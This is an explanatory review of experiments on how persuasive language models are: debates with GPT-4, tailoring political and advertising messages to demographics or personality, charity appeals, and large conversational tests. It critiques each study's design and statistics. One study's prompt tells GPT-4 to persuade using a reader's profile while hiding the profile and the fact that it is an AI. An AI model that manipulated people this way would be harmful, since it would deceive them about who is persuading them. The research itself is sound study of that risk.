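The preprint has a more direct measure of strong opinions, the persuadees' own first ratings. People who started at 2 or 4 had 73% higher odds of changing their rating, in either direction, than people who started at the neutral 3. People who started at 1 or 5 were about as likely to change as the neutral group, even though they could only move one way. Knowledge seems to have mattered more, since debaters were much less likely to change their answers on topics that the Mechanical Turk raters had said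 they knew more about.

Republicans were more easily persuaded than Democrats across all kinds of debate (+60%, 95% CI +6% to +141%). This was the only significant result among 25 demographic comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. Adjusting for demographics hardly changed the effects of the different kinds of debate.

### What GPT-4 wrote

The team used LIWC-22 to compare the debaters' texts. This program counts words in categories such as pronouns and emotions, and scores texts for qualities such as analytical thinking. GPT-4 wrote more analytically than people and relied more on facts and logic. People wrote longer texts that were easier to read, said "I" and "you" more often, told more stories, and appealed more to what they had in common with their opponent. GPT-4's instructions account for some of these differences, including the difference in length.

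Tailored and generic GPT-4, however, wrote almost identically on all of these measures. Salvi and colleagues suspect that tailoring changed GPT-4's choice of arguments but not its style. Salvi told Dolan that in the debates on basic income, for example, GPT-4 presented the policy to Republicans as a source of growth and innovation and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality.

Word counts would probably miss a change of that kind, so the similar style isn't evidence against the explanation. The style would also be similar if the six facts usually made little difference to what GPT-4 wrote. The researchers have published all the debates, so somebody could check by coding the arguments in each one and testing whether they vary with the attributes of the person being persuaded.

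### Most people knew they were debating an AI

About three in four people who debated GPT-4 correctly identified it as an AI. Those who debated another person guessed correctly 52% of the time, no better than chance.

People who believed their opponent was an AI moved further toward its position (+37.4% odds, 95% CI +3.0% to +83.3%). Salvi and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may find it easier to concede a point when they haven't lost to a person. Or the causation may run the other way, with a persuasive, well-written argument leading people to conclude that they were facing an AI.

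The first explanation is that part of GPT-4's advantage came from whether people thought their opponent was a human or an AI, and not from its arguments. When the researchers added these guesses to their statistical model, tailored GPT-4's advantage fell only slightly, from 81.2% to 70.2% (95% CI +17.8% to +146.0%), so the guesses probably don't account for most of the effect. The adjustment is imperfect because people guessed after the debate, when the quality of the arguments could already have influenced them. Telling a random half of the participants whether their opponent was a human or an AI would be a better test, and Salvi and colleagues propose informing participants at the start in future work.

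### Did the humans lose because they didn't believe their own side?

Assigning sides at random may have put the human debaters at a disadvantage that GPT-4 did not share, because some had to argue against their own opinions. Salvi and colleagues found no significant effect of the persuader's initial opinion when they added it to their statistical model. When they ran this check in the preprint on human debates alone, persuaders who disagreed with their assigned side did slightly better, though the difference was not significant (P = 0.18).

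A second check kept only opponents whose assigned side matched their earlier opinion. If insincerity explained GPT-4's advantage, the advantage should have shrunk, but the estimate rose to +122.8%. The smaller sample makes this figure very imprecise, with an interval from +6.2% to +367.3%, so it is not evidence that sincere people argue worse, and the true advantage could be well below 81%. Still, neither check supports the objection, and a large handicap from insincerity would probably have shown up in at least one of them.

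Neither check addresses the persuadees, who were also assigned their sides. Some agreed with their opponent's side from the start and spent ten minutes arguing against their own view. In ordinary arguments people mostly defend their own views, and they may be harder to persuade. Salvi and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with pairs who really disagree.

Salvi and colleagues caution that the debaters were anonymous and knew they were in a study, that conversations on social media have no timed stages, and that Prolific's workers differ from both the American public and the users of other platforms. They call the experiment a proof of concept and leave open how persuasive GPT-4 would be in other settings. Other teams have since compared models with more skilled human opponents.

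## Tailored written messages: a null result and a positive one

Tailoring is easier to test with written messages than with live debates, because nobody has to wait for an opponent and researchers can afford thousands of participants instead of 150 per group. Two 2024 papers that used written messages seem to contradict each other. Both compared a model's tailored texts with other model-written texts, not with human writing. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute found that facts about the reader did not make GPT-4's political messages more persuasive. A team led by Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School, who also led the 2017 experiments with Facebook advertisements, found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's personality or values.

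### GPT-4 with a voter's profile in its prompt

For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts collected responses from 8,587 Americans on Prolific. Participants first reported their age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. The researchers chose these attributes partly because campaigns can find them in voter databases. A custom website then inserted some of the answers into a prompt, and GPT-4 wrote a message in real time.

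The prompt listed the attributes of "Person X" and asked for an argument of around 200 words to persuade this person of a particular position. Separate standing instructions told GPT-4 that it was a political persuasion expert specializing in microtargeting. They also told it to use the attributes to choose its arguments, tone and style, without mentioning the attributes or revealing that it was an AI.

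The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups:

- About 64% read a message tailored to their own attributes. GPT-4 received one, three, five, seven or nine of them.
- About 16% read a generic message. The paper calls it the "best message", but it was simply what GPT-4 wrote without a profile, not the best of several attempts.
- About 10% read a message tailored to the wrong attributes, which differed from the ones they had reported.
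- About 10% were a control group and read no message.

Unlike the debate researchers, Hackenburg and Margetts also asked GPT-4 to persuade when it had no profile. In these generic instructions, they described it as a political persuasion expert and told it to make its message as persuasive as possible.

After reading, participants answered five questions about the policy. They had not rated it beforehand, so each effect is the difference in average support between a group and the control group.

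| Issue | Tailored (pp) | Generic (pp) | Wrongly tailored (pp) | P, tailored against generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 | 0.171 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 | < 0.001 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 | 0.042 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 | 0.547 |
| All four combined | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 | 0.226 |

GPT-4's messages clearly changed opinions on three of the four issues, including digital privacy, where they argued against stronger privacy rights. The exception was renewable energy, which almost everyone already supported, so there was little room to persuade them. Tailoring did not help significantly on any issue, and on China and NATO the tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic ones.

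Across all four issues, the tailored messages were 1.37 points less effective than the generic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The P value of 0.226 implies a standard error of about 1.13 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −3.6 to +0.8. Tailoring could have a small benefit, but these results are hard to reconcile with a benefit of two or three points. The debate experiment, by contrast, could not rule out even a doubling of the odds.

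Giving GPT-4 more information about a participant made little difference. Each additional attribute added an estimated 0.13 points (P = 0.20), or about one point between a message that used one attribute and one that used nine. No single attribute, including party, worked significantly better than the others. Participants aged 46 or older responded more to tailored messages than younger participants did, the only significant difference across the six traits compared.

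Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. First, the strongest argument for a policy may be the same for nearly every reader. Second, GPT-4 may have learned an inaccurate picture of what different groups think. In earlier research they cite, none of nine language models accurately reproduced the opinions of 22 American demographic groups. Third, training on human feedback can push a model toward the most common view in a group. Its messages might then match the average Democrat's beliefs and still strike many Democrats as stereotyped or off-putting.

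The wrongly tailored messages help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. If the reader's identity never mattered, messages written for the wrong profile should work as well as those written for the right one. The two versions did have almost identical effects on digital privacy, but on NATO the wrong profile reduced the effect by 4.7 points compared with the right one (P < 0.001). Readers were therefore sensitive to how GPT-4 used a profile on that issue, yet even the correct profile did not produce a message as persuasive as the generic one. The second and third explanations fit the NATO result better than the first.

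The researchers tested only one model with one style of prompt, and their participants leaned liberal and Democratic. They suggest treating their result as a lower bound on what tailoring with language models can do.

### Advertisements matched to personality

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, mostly tailored messages to psychological traits instead of demographics. Several of their studies used the "Big Five", a standard description of personality by openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They did not write messages for neuroticism because they expected a calm, stable message to appeal to everybody. Other studies used moral foundations (how much weight a person gives to loyalty, care, fairness, purity and authority) or regulatory focus (whether a person is driven more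 by achieving good outcomes or by preventing bad ones).

In the first study, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads for people with different personalities. For example, one prompt was "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic", and the other ad in that pair was for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants compared the two ads on an 11-point scale with one ad at each end, then took a personality test. The researchers checked whether extraverts leaned toward the ad for extraverts, and did the same for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness.

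They report standardized coefficients, written β. In the first study, β for extraversion was 0.40. A person one standard deviation more extraverted than average therefore leaned 0.40 standard deviations further toward the advertisement for extraverts. A β of zero would mean that personality did not predict which advertisement people preferred. The main results for how participants rated the messages were:

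| Text and number of people | Significant matching effects (β) | Not significant |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone advertisements in pairs, 120 people | Openness 0.36, conscientiousness 0.29, extraversion 0.40 | Agreeableness |
| The same advertisements, 471 people | Openness 0.16, conscientiousness 0.20, extraversion 0.29 | Agreeableness |
| Sneaker advertisements in pairs, 192 people | Openness 0.19, extraversion 0.19 | Conscientiousness, agreeableness |
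| Appeals to exercise more, same 192 people | None | Regulatory focus (0.12) |
| Five climate speeches, same 192 people | Loyalty 0.17, fairness 0.25, authority 0.22 | Purity, care |
| iPhone advertisements shown one at a time, 192 people | Openness 0.24, extraversion 0.35 | |
| Climate speeches shown one at a time, 196 people | Political ideology 0.18 | |
| One iPhone advertisement per person, 320 people | Extraversion 0.25 | |
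| One climate speech per person, same 320 people | Political ideology 0.23 | |

Openness and extraversion produced the most consistent effects. The effects in the first study, which had only 120 participants, were smaller when the researchers repeated it with 471. Still, of the 33 effects they tested across the paper, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were significant, far more than chance would produce. Telling some participants in the larger iPhone study that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities did not significantly change the matching effects.

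The results were weaker when participants named a price. When people saw the iPhone advertisements one at a time, each standard deviation of extraversion added $33 to the price they said they would pay after seeing the advertisement for extraverts. In the preregistered study, where each person saw only one iPhone advertisement and one climate speech, matching had no significant effect on the price or on donations to the politician. Matz and colleagues note that what people say they would do is generally harder to change than how they rate a message.

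Study 4 was the first to compare tailored texts with generic ones. The previous three studies had compared texts written for different kinds of people. The researchers invited back participants from those studies, whose personality scores they already had, and 297 took part. The paper's total of 1,788 participants therefore counts these people twice. For each person, the researchers picked the trait on which that person was furthest from average and had ChatGPT write two advertisements tailored to it, one for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike sneakers. A person whose most unusual trait was low conscientiousness might read about sleeping in and ignoring schedules.

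Among the first advertisements that people saw, the tailored ones for Rome scored 0.43 points higher than the generic ones on a seven-point effectiveness scale (P = 0.008). People who read the tailored ones were also willing to pay $117 more for the trip. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both versions, the differences were smaller (0.24 points and $58) but still significant. For the sneakers, none of the differences was significant, though all favored the tailored version.

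The Rome result is the paper's best evidence that tailoring can beat a generic text, but the generic text was not a very strong comparison. Its prompt was just "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome". The prompts for the tailored advertisements described a reader, which may have led ChatGPT to write something more specific and lively that would have appealed to most people. In the examples that Matz and colleagues print, the generic advertisement has about 70 words and the tailored ones have about 95 to 120. They could have tested this by showing some participants an advertisement written for a different personality, as Hackenburg and Margetts did with their wrong profiles. If the wrong advertisement had also beaten the generic one, the personality match could not have been the reason.

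### Political advertisements matched to openness

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) applied personality matching to politics. They focused on openness to experience and recruited people in the United Kingdom through Prolific. Each participant rated ten political advertisements for persuasiveness on a five-point scale, then took a short test of openness.

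The researchers began with real advertisements that had run on Facebook. A computer model that they had developed earlier scored each advertisement for how much it should appeal to open people. They then calculated the distance between the reader and the text:

mismatch = | reader's openness − advertisement's openness |

Both measures are in standard deviations from their averages. Each additional standard deviation of mismatch lowered the persuasiveness rating by 0.07 points in a study of 440 people and by 0.08 points in a study of 804.

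The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite existing advertisements in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. For each model, they picked the ten pairs whose versions differed most and tested them on about 800 people. The penalty for a mismatch was 0.01 points with GPT-3's versions, which narrowly missed significance (P = 0.057), and 0.03 points with ChatGPT's, which was significant. Both penalties were smaller than with the real advertisements.

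Simchon and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are small but argue that they could matter in a close election. They simulated 100,000 people and estimated that replacing a typically mismatched advertisement with a perfectly matched one would persuade 2,490 more of them. They counted people as persuaded if they rated the advertisement above the middle of the persuasiveness scale. The researchers did not simulate changes in opinion of a party or policy, or measure them in the experiments, so the figure is not an estimate of votes.

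In Simchon and colleagues' studies with GPT-3 and ChatGPT, every advertisement was for readers either high or low in openness, and there was no generic version. Noels and colleagues are therefore not quite accurate when they summarize the paper as showing that people found personality-matched advertisements more persuasive than generic ones.

### Better than what?

Comparing a matched text with a mismatched one can make tailoring look useful when it adds nothing. Suppose a city wants more support for bus lanes and has a model write three texts, which raise support by the following numbers of percentage points:

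| | Effect on introverts | Effect on extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Text for introverts | 5 | 1 |
| Text for extraverts | 1 | 5 |
| Generic text | 5 | 5 |

If the city sent everyone the generic text, support would rise by 5 points, the same as with matched texts, and the city wouldn't need to know anyone's personality. An experiment with only the matched and mismatched texts would show gains of 5 points and 1 point, which would make tailoring appear to increase the message's effect fivefold. That 4-point difference is real, but it arises entirely because the mismatched text is less persuasive than the generic one.

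Tailored texts could even raise support less than the generic text does. If the city guesses personalities from online activity and gets one in five wrong, its tailored texts will raise support by an average of only 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 points.

Hackenburg and Margetts's results for NATO follow a similar pattern. GPT-4 did best without a profile, achieving 8.37 points with a generic message, compared with 5.62 using the right profile and 0.96 using the wrong one. If they had compared only the right and wrong profiles, they would have found a highly significant advantage for tailoring.

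Psychologists have found the same problem with messages not written by AI. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, wrote liberal, conservative and neutral advertisements for an invented crime-reduction charity and showed one to each of 1,101 Americans. They estimated that, among moderate liberals, the conservative advertisement lowered attitudes toward the charity by 1.05 standard deviations compared with the neutral one, while the liberal advertisement raised them by only 0.07. Without the neutral version, the harm done by the conservative advertisement would have looked like a benefit of matching. These advertisements explicitly appealed to political identities, so an iPhone advertisement written for the wrong personality would probably do much less harm.

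This limits what most of Matz and colleagues' studies and both of Simchon and colleagues' AI studies can show. They are good evidence that models can write texts that appeal to some personalities more than others, but they do not establish that a sender would do better with those texts than with a good generic one. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly separate the benefit of matching from the harm of mismatching, but cite Study 4 as some evidence for a benefit.

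### Rating a message and changing one's mind

The papers also measure different outcomes. Hackenburg and Margetts asked people what they thought of a policy, while Matz and colleagues and Simchon and colleagues mostly asked what people thought of a text. Someone who already wants strong action on climate change may rate a speech about fairness as highly persuasive without changing their opinion. Another reader may find a message clumsy but learn a fact from it that changes their mind.

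Simchon and colleagues defend their use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which self-reported persuasion had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. The two are related, but fairly loosely, since one measure accounts for about 17% (0.41 squared) of the variation in the other. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and actual changes in attitude as separate outcomes. It cites recent experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect their donations.

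The 11-point scale widens this gap. Each end represents one of the two advertisements, so the scale records which one a person prefers, even if neither would make them buy a phone. Matz and colleagues chose it to keep people's general liking for iPhones from affecting the result. This makes it a sensitive test of whether the model could match an advertisement to the trait, but a poor measure of how well an advertisement would sell phones. Their later studies dropped the scale and still found matching effects on ratings, so the scale did not create the effect.

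### Teeny and Matz's objection

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz responded to the null result in a letter to the journal. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) describes two objections from the letter: that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough, and that a null result was to be expected because the researchers had given GPT-4 "simple sociodemographics" instead of "rich psychological characteristics".

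There is good evidence for the first objection. Hackenburg and Margetts asked participants what kind of person would find their message most compelling. People who read a message tailored to them were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic message to choose someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. If readers could hardly tell that a message suited them, its failure to persuade them more is a weak test of tailoring in general. Hackenburg and Margetts agree with the objection and point out that their paper reported the figure.

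The second objection is that knowing someone is 45 and lives in Ohio reveals little about what they want, whereas knowing that they worry about losing what they have suggests an argument. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, combined 702 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.20 between persuasion and matching a message to people's goals, values or other motivations. Earlier reviews of matching to characteristics such as age had mostly found correlations below 0.10. The 0.20 may overstate the advantage over a good generic text, since the effects were largest in experiments that compared the matched message with one that conflicted with people's motivations.

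Hackenburg and Margetts reply that decades of political science show how strongly party, race, age and gender shape political attitudes. They add that campaigns can obtain these facts, while personality scores are much harder to get. They also defend their design, which had a large sample and measured attitudes instead of impressions of a text. They deny having concluded that AI cannot make tailoring work, and say they claimed that giving a model personal data does not guarantee more persuasive messages.

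Hackenburg and Margetts' reply to the second objection seems stronger than the objection, at least for politics. Three of their ten attributes were party, ideology and political engagement, and Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues count political ideology among the motivations that messages can match. In Matz and colleagues' studies, political ideology predicted which climate speeches people preferred. If ideology is informative enough to produce positive results there, it is hard to dismiss as too simple when included in GPT-4's prompt. But Teeny and Matz could still be right that personality would have worked better, because Hackenburg and Margetts did not test it.

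An experiment that gave a model personality scores, measured opinions on policies and included generic and wrongly tailored messages would address most of this disagreement. Teeny and Matz have since proposed a classification of such studies in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026). According to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), its four categories are how researchers collect personal information, what kind they use, how they turn it into a message and how they deliver that message. The categories don't include the choice of comparison text, which probably explains as much of the disagreement as any of them. Kellogg Insight also describes the common theme of research in this field as individualized messages performing better, which leaves out the null results.

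### Newer tests

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, came closest to repeating Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment. In May 2024 they had GPT-4 argue against people's existing views on immigration in one study (1,862 participants) and on politics in the classroom in another (1,819 participants). Some participants read a single generic message, others read a single message tailored to their demographics, party and ideology, and two further groups had conversations with GPT-4. The researchers measured each person's change in views by asking the same policy questions before and after.

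Most of the messages and conversations moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups. Argyle and colleagues had predicted that tailored messages would be more persuasive than generic ones, but they found no detectable difference. They estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so a large benefit from tailoring is unlikely. They could still have missed a benefit of one point, which would be between a quarter and two-fifths of a message's total effect.

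They also examined how tailoring changed the messages. A program that maps similar texts close together put the tailored and generic messages in separate clusters. But when another model summarized each message's main argument in one sentence, the summaries overlapped almost completely, so GPT-4 seems to have presented much the same case in different words. Salvi and colleagues, however, suspected that tailoring in their debates had changed the arguments but not the style. The one-sentence summaries may also miss differences in argument, since two arguments for more border spending could have the same summary and still appeal to different fears.

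Simchon's group has continued to find an advantage for personality matching. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Carrella, Simchon and colleagues compared targeted and non-targeted political messages in three studies, with and without a pop-up warning. The targeted messages were more persuasive even when the warning appeared. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), on appeals for donations, reports that messages tailored to the wrong reader consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one of two studies. As of November 2026, *Sensed but Not Told* still describes the evidence on tailoring as divided.

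The main experiments used the 2023 and 2024 versions of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and current models are far more capable. A newer model might understand its readers better and avoid stereotypes, which is why Hackenburg and Margetts expect their result to be a lower bound. But a newer model should also write better generic messages, and tailoring becomes more valuable only if tailored messages improve by more. In conversation, a model can also learn about people from what they say, so a profile supplied in advance might matter less, or the model might use the profile better.

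## Appeals and advertisements written by people and by models for a described reader

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments in which people and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote short charity appeals for the same kind of reader, and Americans decided how much money to give in response. The readers could not argue their own case first or reply to the appeals.

### Who wrote the appeals

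The researchers described readers by age, gender, political views and religiosity, and used three versions of the appeals. The generic version was written for readers in general, the tailored version for the reader's own demographic group, and the falsely tailored version for a different group.

Fifteen people with academic training in the behavioral sciences wrote the human appeals for Study 1, tailoring them to randomly selected groups. They were apparently unpaid, since the researchers list payment among the changes they made for Study 2.

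The researchers made those changes to give people a better chance against the model. They hired 164 Americans on Prolific, who wrote 327 posts. Each writer earned $1, and those who wrote the ten most effective posts received another $10. Writers had 280 characters per post and could use a search engine but not a chatbot. They wrote tailored posts only for their own demographic group, so they thought about what would convince "SOMEONE LIKE YOU" instead of studying a stranger's profile.

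GPT-4.5 wrote its posts only once, for Study 1, and the researchers reused them in Study 2.

### Ten cents to give away

Each participant saw six posts on one page, one for each combination of writer and version. They could divide a bonus of up to 10 cents among the charities or keep it. Without being told who had written each post, they also marked it as liked, disliked or neutral and rated its persuasiveness from 1 to 7. The first two rows of the table show the average share of the bonus that a post received, and the last three show differences measured in standard deviations.

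| | Study 1 (658 people) | Study 2 (642 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written posts | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.5's posts | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| Tailored against generic | +0.02 (P = 0.69) | +0.12 (P = 0.010) |
| Tailored against falsely tailored | +0.09 (P = 0.013) | +0.13 (P = 0.007) |
| Falsely tailored against generic | −0.05 (P = 0.11) | about −0.01 |

GPT-4.5's posts raised significantly more money than the human posts in both studies, but the sums were tiny. In Study 2, the difference was 2.8% of 10 cents, or about 0.3 cents per post.

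The gap was wider in Study 2, even though the crowdworkers had a financial incentive and wrote for people like themselves. This doesn't show that the incentive failed, because they also had less training than the academics and wrote shorter posts. The crowdworkers' posts averaged 30 words, GPT-4.5's 36 and the academics' 39. Length can't fully explain GPT-4.5's advantage, because the academics wrote longer posts and still raised less.

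Tailoring increased donations in Study 2, from 11.1% of the bonus for generic posts to 13.7%, but made almost no difference in Study 1. Falsely tailored posts raised the least in both studies, though in Study 2 they received 11.0%, about the same as generic posts. The researchers conclude that false tailoring consistently does worse than no tailoring, but their donation results show only that it does worse than correct tailoring.

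The conclusion fits the likes and ratings better, though mainly for GPT-4.5's posts. In Study 2, participants rated GPT-4.5's generic posts 4.94 for persuasiveness, its tailored posts 4.93 and its falsely tailored posts 4.55. The corresponding scores for human-written posts were 4.40, 4.53 and 4.44, too close to distinguish. Perhaps GPT-4.5 tailored its posts more obviously, so readers noticed when a post was meant for somebody else.

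### Why tailoring helped in only one study

The researchers think tailoring worked better in Study 2 because the writers were closer to their readers. In Study 1, the academics had to write for many different groups, which is harder than writing for their own group.

This can explain a change in the human posts, but GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both studies. In Study 1, tailoring made no detectable difference to what those posts raised (P = 0.77). In Study 2, the gain was at least as large for GPT-4.5's posts (P = 0.059) as for the human ones (P = 0.151), because the standard errors were the same and a smaller P value therefore means a larger gain. The researchers' explanation does not account for roughly half of the effect.

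Chance is a simpler explanation. The estimated benefit of tailoring was 0.02 standard deviations in Study 1 and 0.12 in Study 2, and a rough calculation from their confidence intervals gives a P value of about 0.07 for the difference. Both results are compatible with a true benefit of about 0.05 standard deviations.

### People with time to use a profile

Outside a timed debate, GPT-4.5 did not gain detectably more from tailoring than people did, although Salvi and colleagues claim that GPT-4 uses personal information better than people do. For donations, the interaction between writer and version was not significant in Study 1 (P = 0.96) or Study 2. GPT-4.5's advantage seems to come mostly from writing better appeals in general.

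Unlike a canvasser or a chatbot, a written post cannot answer a hesitant donor. The six posts also competed for the same 10 cents, so one could do well by taking money from the others. A charity would want to know whether tailoring increases total giving, and testing that would require showing different people different kinds of post. Participants were also giving away the researchers' money, and people may be more careful with their own.

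### One-line advertisements for an invented phone

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared ads written by people with ads written by models. In the first part of the study, GPT-3.5 wrote one line advertising a phone called Xphone to people high in openness and another to people high in neuroticism. The prompts included an instruction not to mention the trait.

The human-written lines came from *The effects of trait-based personalization in social media advertising* (Winter, Maslowska and Vos, 2021), an experiment with 936 participants. Matching messages to personality had only limited effects in that experiment and did not consistently improve attitudes toward the products. Writing lines that perform as well is therefore a modest achievement for a model, even though Meguellati and colleagues call the human writers experts.

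Meguellati and colleagues had 400 Mechanical Turk workers rate one of the four advertisements, choose their favorite from all four, and then take a personality test. People high in openness gave GPT-3.5's openness advertisement an average product rating of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 from everyone else. This compares different people reading the same text, so the gap could also arise if open people like new phones more. Neither writer's neuroticism advertisement did better with the people it was meant for.

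When participants chose a favorite, GPT-3.5's advertisements received 51.1% of the choices and the human ones 48.9%. These figures combine participants of all personalities, so they don't measure how well either writer tailored the advertisements to their readers. The results were less even for two of the traits. The human advertisement for openness beat GPT-3.5's by 31.8% to 26.2%, while GPT-3.5's advertisement for neuroticism beat the human one by 24.9% to 17.0%. Each writer had only one sentence per trait, so a different sentence could have changed either result.

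### Advertisements for everybody

In the second part, Meguellati and colleagues used no information about the reader. They showed each of 800 Prolific workers a pair of complete advertisements for the same phone, one made by a person and one by AI, with different text and pictures. Both advertisements in a pair used the same persuasion principle, and a separate group of 200 workers judged each pair.

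| Principle | Chose the AI advertisement |
|---|---|
| Authority (expert endorsement) | 63.0% |
| Consensus (popularity with other buyers) | 62.5% |
| Cognition (reasons and product features) | 59.5% |
| Scarcity (limited availability) | 51.5% |
| All four | 59.1% |

Meguellati and colleagues describe models progressing from matching people at personalization to surpassing them at persuasion. The two parts of their study can't show that models are better at general appeals than at tailored ones, because too much else changed between them. In the second part, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 or Llama 4 wrote the text, and Midjourney generated the pictures.

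One of the researchers also chose which AI-generated version to use for each principle. Meguellati and colleagues consider this a conservative test because that person had no advertising training, but even an amateur can improve the result by choosing the best of several versions. They do not say who made the human advertisements or whether anyone selected those in the same way. Each principle had only one pair of advertisements, so the percentages may reflect these eight advertisements more than a general difference between people and models.

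### Recognizing the AI advertisement

After choosing, participants guessed which advertisement was AI-generated, and 58.4% were right.

| Guess | Chose AI advertisement | Chose human advertisement | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 235 | 232 | 50.3% |
| Wrong | 238 | 95 | 71.5% |

Meguellati and colleagues interpret the 21.2 percentage point gap as a penalty for being recognized as AI. Among the people who guessed right, 50.3% chose the AI advertisement and 49.7% chose the human one, so the result in that group was a tie. Meguellati and colleagues argue that the AI advertisements still won, but they compare the 50.3% with the 40.9% of all participants who chose the human ones.

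There may be no penalty. People guessed after they had chosen, and 470 of the 800 thought AI had made the advertisement they had rejected. If everyone had simply attributed the rejected advertisement to AI 59% of the time, with no ability to recognize AI and no prejudice against it, the same table would still show a gap of about 17 points. It is also too strong to say that 29.4% of participants chose AI "despite knowing its origin", because they had only guessed it, and random guesses would be right half the time. The debate experiment also asked for guesses afterward and so had the same weakness, though its result went the other way.

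### What a wrong profile costs

Tailoring is worthwhile only if the sender's information is right often enough. Let G be the gain from a correctly tailored message over a generic one, L the loss from a wrongly tailored one, and p the share of readers whose profile is correct. The average advantage of tailoring is then:

p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when p is greater than L / (G + L). The donation experiments give very different values for that threshold:

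| Measure | Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations, Study 1 (standard deviations) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 71% |
| Donations, Study 2 (% of bonus) | 2.6 | 0.1 | 4% |
| Likes for GPT-4.5's posts, Study 2 (−1 to 1) | 0.03 | 0.19 | 86% |
| Ratings of GPT-4.5's posts, Study 2 (1 to 7) | −0.01 | 0.39 | Never worthwhile |

Suppose a charity's profiles are correct for 80% of its readers. Based on the Study 1 donation figures, the charity would gain 0.8 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.006 standard deviations from tailoring, which is practically nothing. Based on the Study 2 figures, it would gain 0.8 × 2.6 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 2.06% of the bonus, most of the 2.6% it would gain if every profile were correct.

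The donation researchers advise fundraisers to send generic appeals if they doubt their data. That advice makes sense for likes and ratings, which a wrong profile lowered much more than a correct one raised. For donations, whether it makes sense depends on which study one believes, and the thresholds are very imprecise. The 71% figure, for instance, comes from two differences that could both be zero. Real profiles may also be only partly wrong, for example with the right age but the wrong politics, and such errors might do less harm.

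Even with accurate data, a tailored message can reach someone it wasn't written for. Meta's automated system treats an advertiser's chosen audience as a suggestion and may show the advertisement to other people if it predicts that they will respond (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026, *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*).

In one study, researchers ran model-written advertisements on Meta's platforms for women, men, young adults and older adults in the United Kingdom. The tailored versions did not get significantly more likes, shares, comments and saves than the generic ones. One type of tailoring significantly reduced engagement among older adults, although older adults surveyed had thought their peers would prefer it. Meta's software selected which people within each group saw each version, so the results reflect that selection as well as the text.

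## Tailoring in conversation: the large tests

Unlike a written message, a chatbot can respond to how people react, drawing on a profile at every turn or asking them what they think. The three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, are by far the largest test of whether a profile still helps in conversation. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for 707 positions on British political issues. The experiments had no human persuaders, so they can show what tailoring adds to a model's persuasiveness but not whether models persuade better than people.

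### How the conversations worked

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific between December 2024 and May 2025. In all, 42,357 people took part, some more than once, so the reported total is 76,977 participants.

Each participant read a position, such as cutting carbon emissions to net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They answered three questions about it on scales from 0 to 100 and explained their opinion in their own words. They then chatted with a model for two to ten turns and answered the same questions again. They could stop after two turns and still receive full payment, but stayed on average for seven turns and nine minutes. A control group chatted about unrelated subjects such as pets and phones.

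The researchers randomly chose which conversations to tailor. They told the models to persuade in both versions, whereas in the GPT-4 debates only the tailored instructions mentioned persuasion.

### Three ways of using personal information

The simplest method was to put the information in the prompt. In the first experiment, the researchers gave the model the participant's opening rating and written explanation, and told it to use them to tailor its replies. If someone wrote that they opposed net zero because their heating bill had doubled, the model could address the bill in its first message. In the later experiments, they added nine attributes: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion, and how much the issue mattered to the person.

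Another method was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on selected examples so that it imitates them. The researchers used about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Around half included personal information, so the model could learn how successful persuaders had used it.

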